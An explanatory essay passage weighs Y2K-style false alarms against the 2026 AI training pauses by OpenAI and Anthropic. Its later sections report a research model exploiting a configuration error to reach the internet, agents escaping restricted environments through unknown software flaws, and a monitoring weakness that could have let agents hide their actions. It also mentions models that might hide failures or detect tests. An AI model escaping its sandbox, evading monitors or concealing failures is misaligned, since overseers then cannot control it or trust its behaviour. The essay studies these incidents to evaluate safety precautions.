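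Pinker also argues that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. He says that fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. The American government justified invading Iraq in 2003 by citing the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. Pinker adds that the great powers will not rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly because they want to keep them available against other supposed existential threats.

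These examples show that a precaution can lead to war, and the rule can include that harm. In both main examples, the harm came from aggressive responses, namely building weapons and invading a country. Correcting a payroll program or postponing a model's training is much less likely to cause such harm. But Pinker's warning would apply to a government that threatened to bomb another country's data centres. It also applies to companies and governments that speed up their AI work because they fear a rival's. They could be making the same mistake as in the missile gap, which was a false alarm about a rival's progress.

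He also objects that people can worry about only so much. Warnings about exotic dangers may make climate change and nuclear war seem less urgent, or make people give up. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looked grim and that they should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey doesn't show that warnings caused this attitude, since gloomy people may be more likely to believe in collapse. The Y2K warnings are also a counterexample. They led organisations to make repairs, perhaps because the repairs were a task that people could finish.

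### When is it sensible to wait for failures?

Fix on failure makes sense when failures are small, contained and reversible. One commenter on the 2006 post guessed that a repair costs ten times as much after a failure as before it. At that ratio, an owner with 100 similar systems should wait if fewer than 10 are likely to fail, provided that the failures do little damage before they are fixed.

It is often unsafe to wait until a system fails before fixing it. A software engineer who worked on medical laboratory systems told Quiggin that samples spoil, some tests are urgent, and a failure creates a backlog that grows by the hour. If all the blood-testing instruments had failed at once, many patients could have suffered before anyone repaired the equipment. Another commenter said that you can replace a light bulb when it fails, but you would not want to wait for a veranda to collapse under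 your guests.

People who fear extinction from AI say that waiting to fix AI until after it fails is unacceptable because nobody would be left to fix it. This is true of extinction, but most AI failures are much smaller. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund, the company can correct it. AI companies have also been able to respond to more serious failures. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organisations by AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September 2026. None of the break-ins was a catastrophe, and they revealed faults that the companies could fix.

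The disagreement is therefore partly about whether small failures will always come first and teach people enough to prevent a large one. If so, companies can rely for longer on fixing problems as they appear. Cotra fears that a more capable system could hide its failures until it was too late to stop it, in which case the earlier, small failures would give false reassurance. The incidents of 2026 support the first view so far, but only for systems that people could still stop.

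### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

A false alarm does harm if it makes people ignore the next warning. Researchers have studied this "cry-wolf effect" most closely with American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. But longer notice of a tornado reduced deaths by about as much. The weather service therefore could not reduce casualties just by issuing more or fewer warnings.

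Casualty figures do not show whether people ignored the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done in response. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, yet they did not seem to know that their county had more of them. About 65 per cent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the true rate did not predict their answers. Trainor and colleagues advise considerable caution about the result.

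In a larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. On average, though, almost 90 per cent of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. An effect might have been hard to detect with so few people living where warnings were usually right.

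The evidence on whether false alarms damage trust is mixed, and it comes from frequent local warnings to shelter for a short time. To heed a warning about AI, companies and governments would have to give up money or time for years, so a false alarm might damage trust more. But Y2K was a single case, and many people who think it was a false alarm, including Pinker, still take other warnings seriously.

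How people phrase a warning may matter more than how often they give one. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people lose faith fastest when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings. It also mentions the lasting criticism that followed the failure to warn people before the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) similarly advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism. Someone who says AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster this decade will lose less credibility if none happens than someone who says AI will cause one.

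### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide how much precaution to take without knowing whether the danger was real. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September, this time for 11 days, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

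OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and would begin training its next one in January instead of November. He said no incident had prompted this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its models from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

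Amodei called the delays costly, but Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that a reputation for safety was worth more. A delay of weeks is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up AI, so a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify it.

If 2027 passes without a disaster, people will again be able to explain the result in two ways, and it will fit both about equally well. Supporters of the pauses will say that the extra work kept the models under control, while sceptics will say that Amodei is selling protection against a disaster the models were never going to cause.

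OpenAI's September pause produced some evidence. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. In some cases they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. Like the faults engineers found before 2000, these flaws needed repair but might never have caused a catastrophe.

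### How could a quiet outcome tell us more?

Predictions are more useful if people write them down with a date and a result that would prove them wrong, and if they cover what will happen without the precautions. For example, Quiggin and his fellow sceptics predicted in 1999 that even countries, schools and businesses that had done little to prepare would have no serious trouble. An opponent of the AI pauses could similarly predict that companies that do not pause will have no serious break-ins by the end of 2027, and a supporter could predict how many they will have.

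It would also help if companies published how many systems they checked, how many were faulty, what each fault could have done, and whether an outsider had confirmed the repair. A list of alarming faults can make any danger look common if it leaves out the number of systems that were fine. Quiggin complains that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the Y2K problem was or whether the repairs were worth their cost. A commenter on his 2006 post replied that such a study was impossible because each owner had to examine its own code. Owners could still have pooled their results afterwards, but few of them did.

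The best evidence of whether repairs were needed would come from systems that people deliberately left alone. An organisation with 1,000 unimportant programs could have chosen 50 at random and not repaired them. If none of the 50 had failed seriously, the organisation could have been about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of the others would have failed seriously without repairs. There will be another chance to run this test in January 2038, when computers that count the seconds since 1970 in a signed 32-bit number will pass the largest value it can hold and jump to a negative one. Engineers are already repairing these systems.

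With AI, researchers can run the same model in a sealed environment with and without a safeguard, and count how often it tries to escape. If it tries in 30 of 100 runs without the safeguard and in 1 of 100 with it, the safeguard has an effect, even if nothing ever goes wrong outside the laboratory. A model that detects the test may behave differently elsewhere, so researchers would need to make the environment realistic. They could also compare companies that pause with companies that do not, but the comparison is poor if the companies that do not pause copy the others' repairs, as many unprepared countries may have done before 2000.
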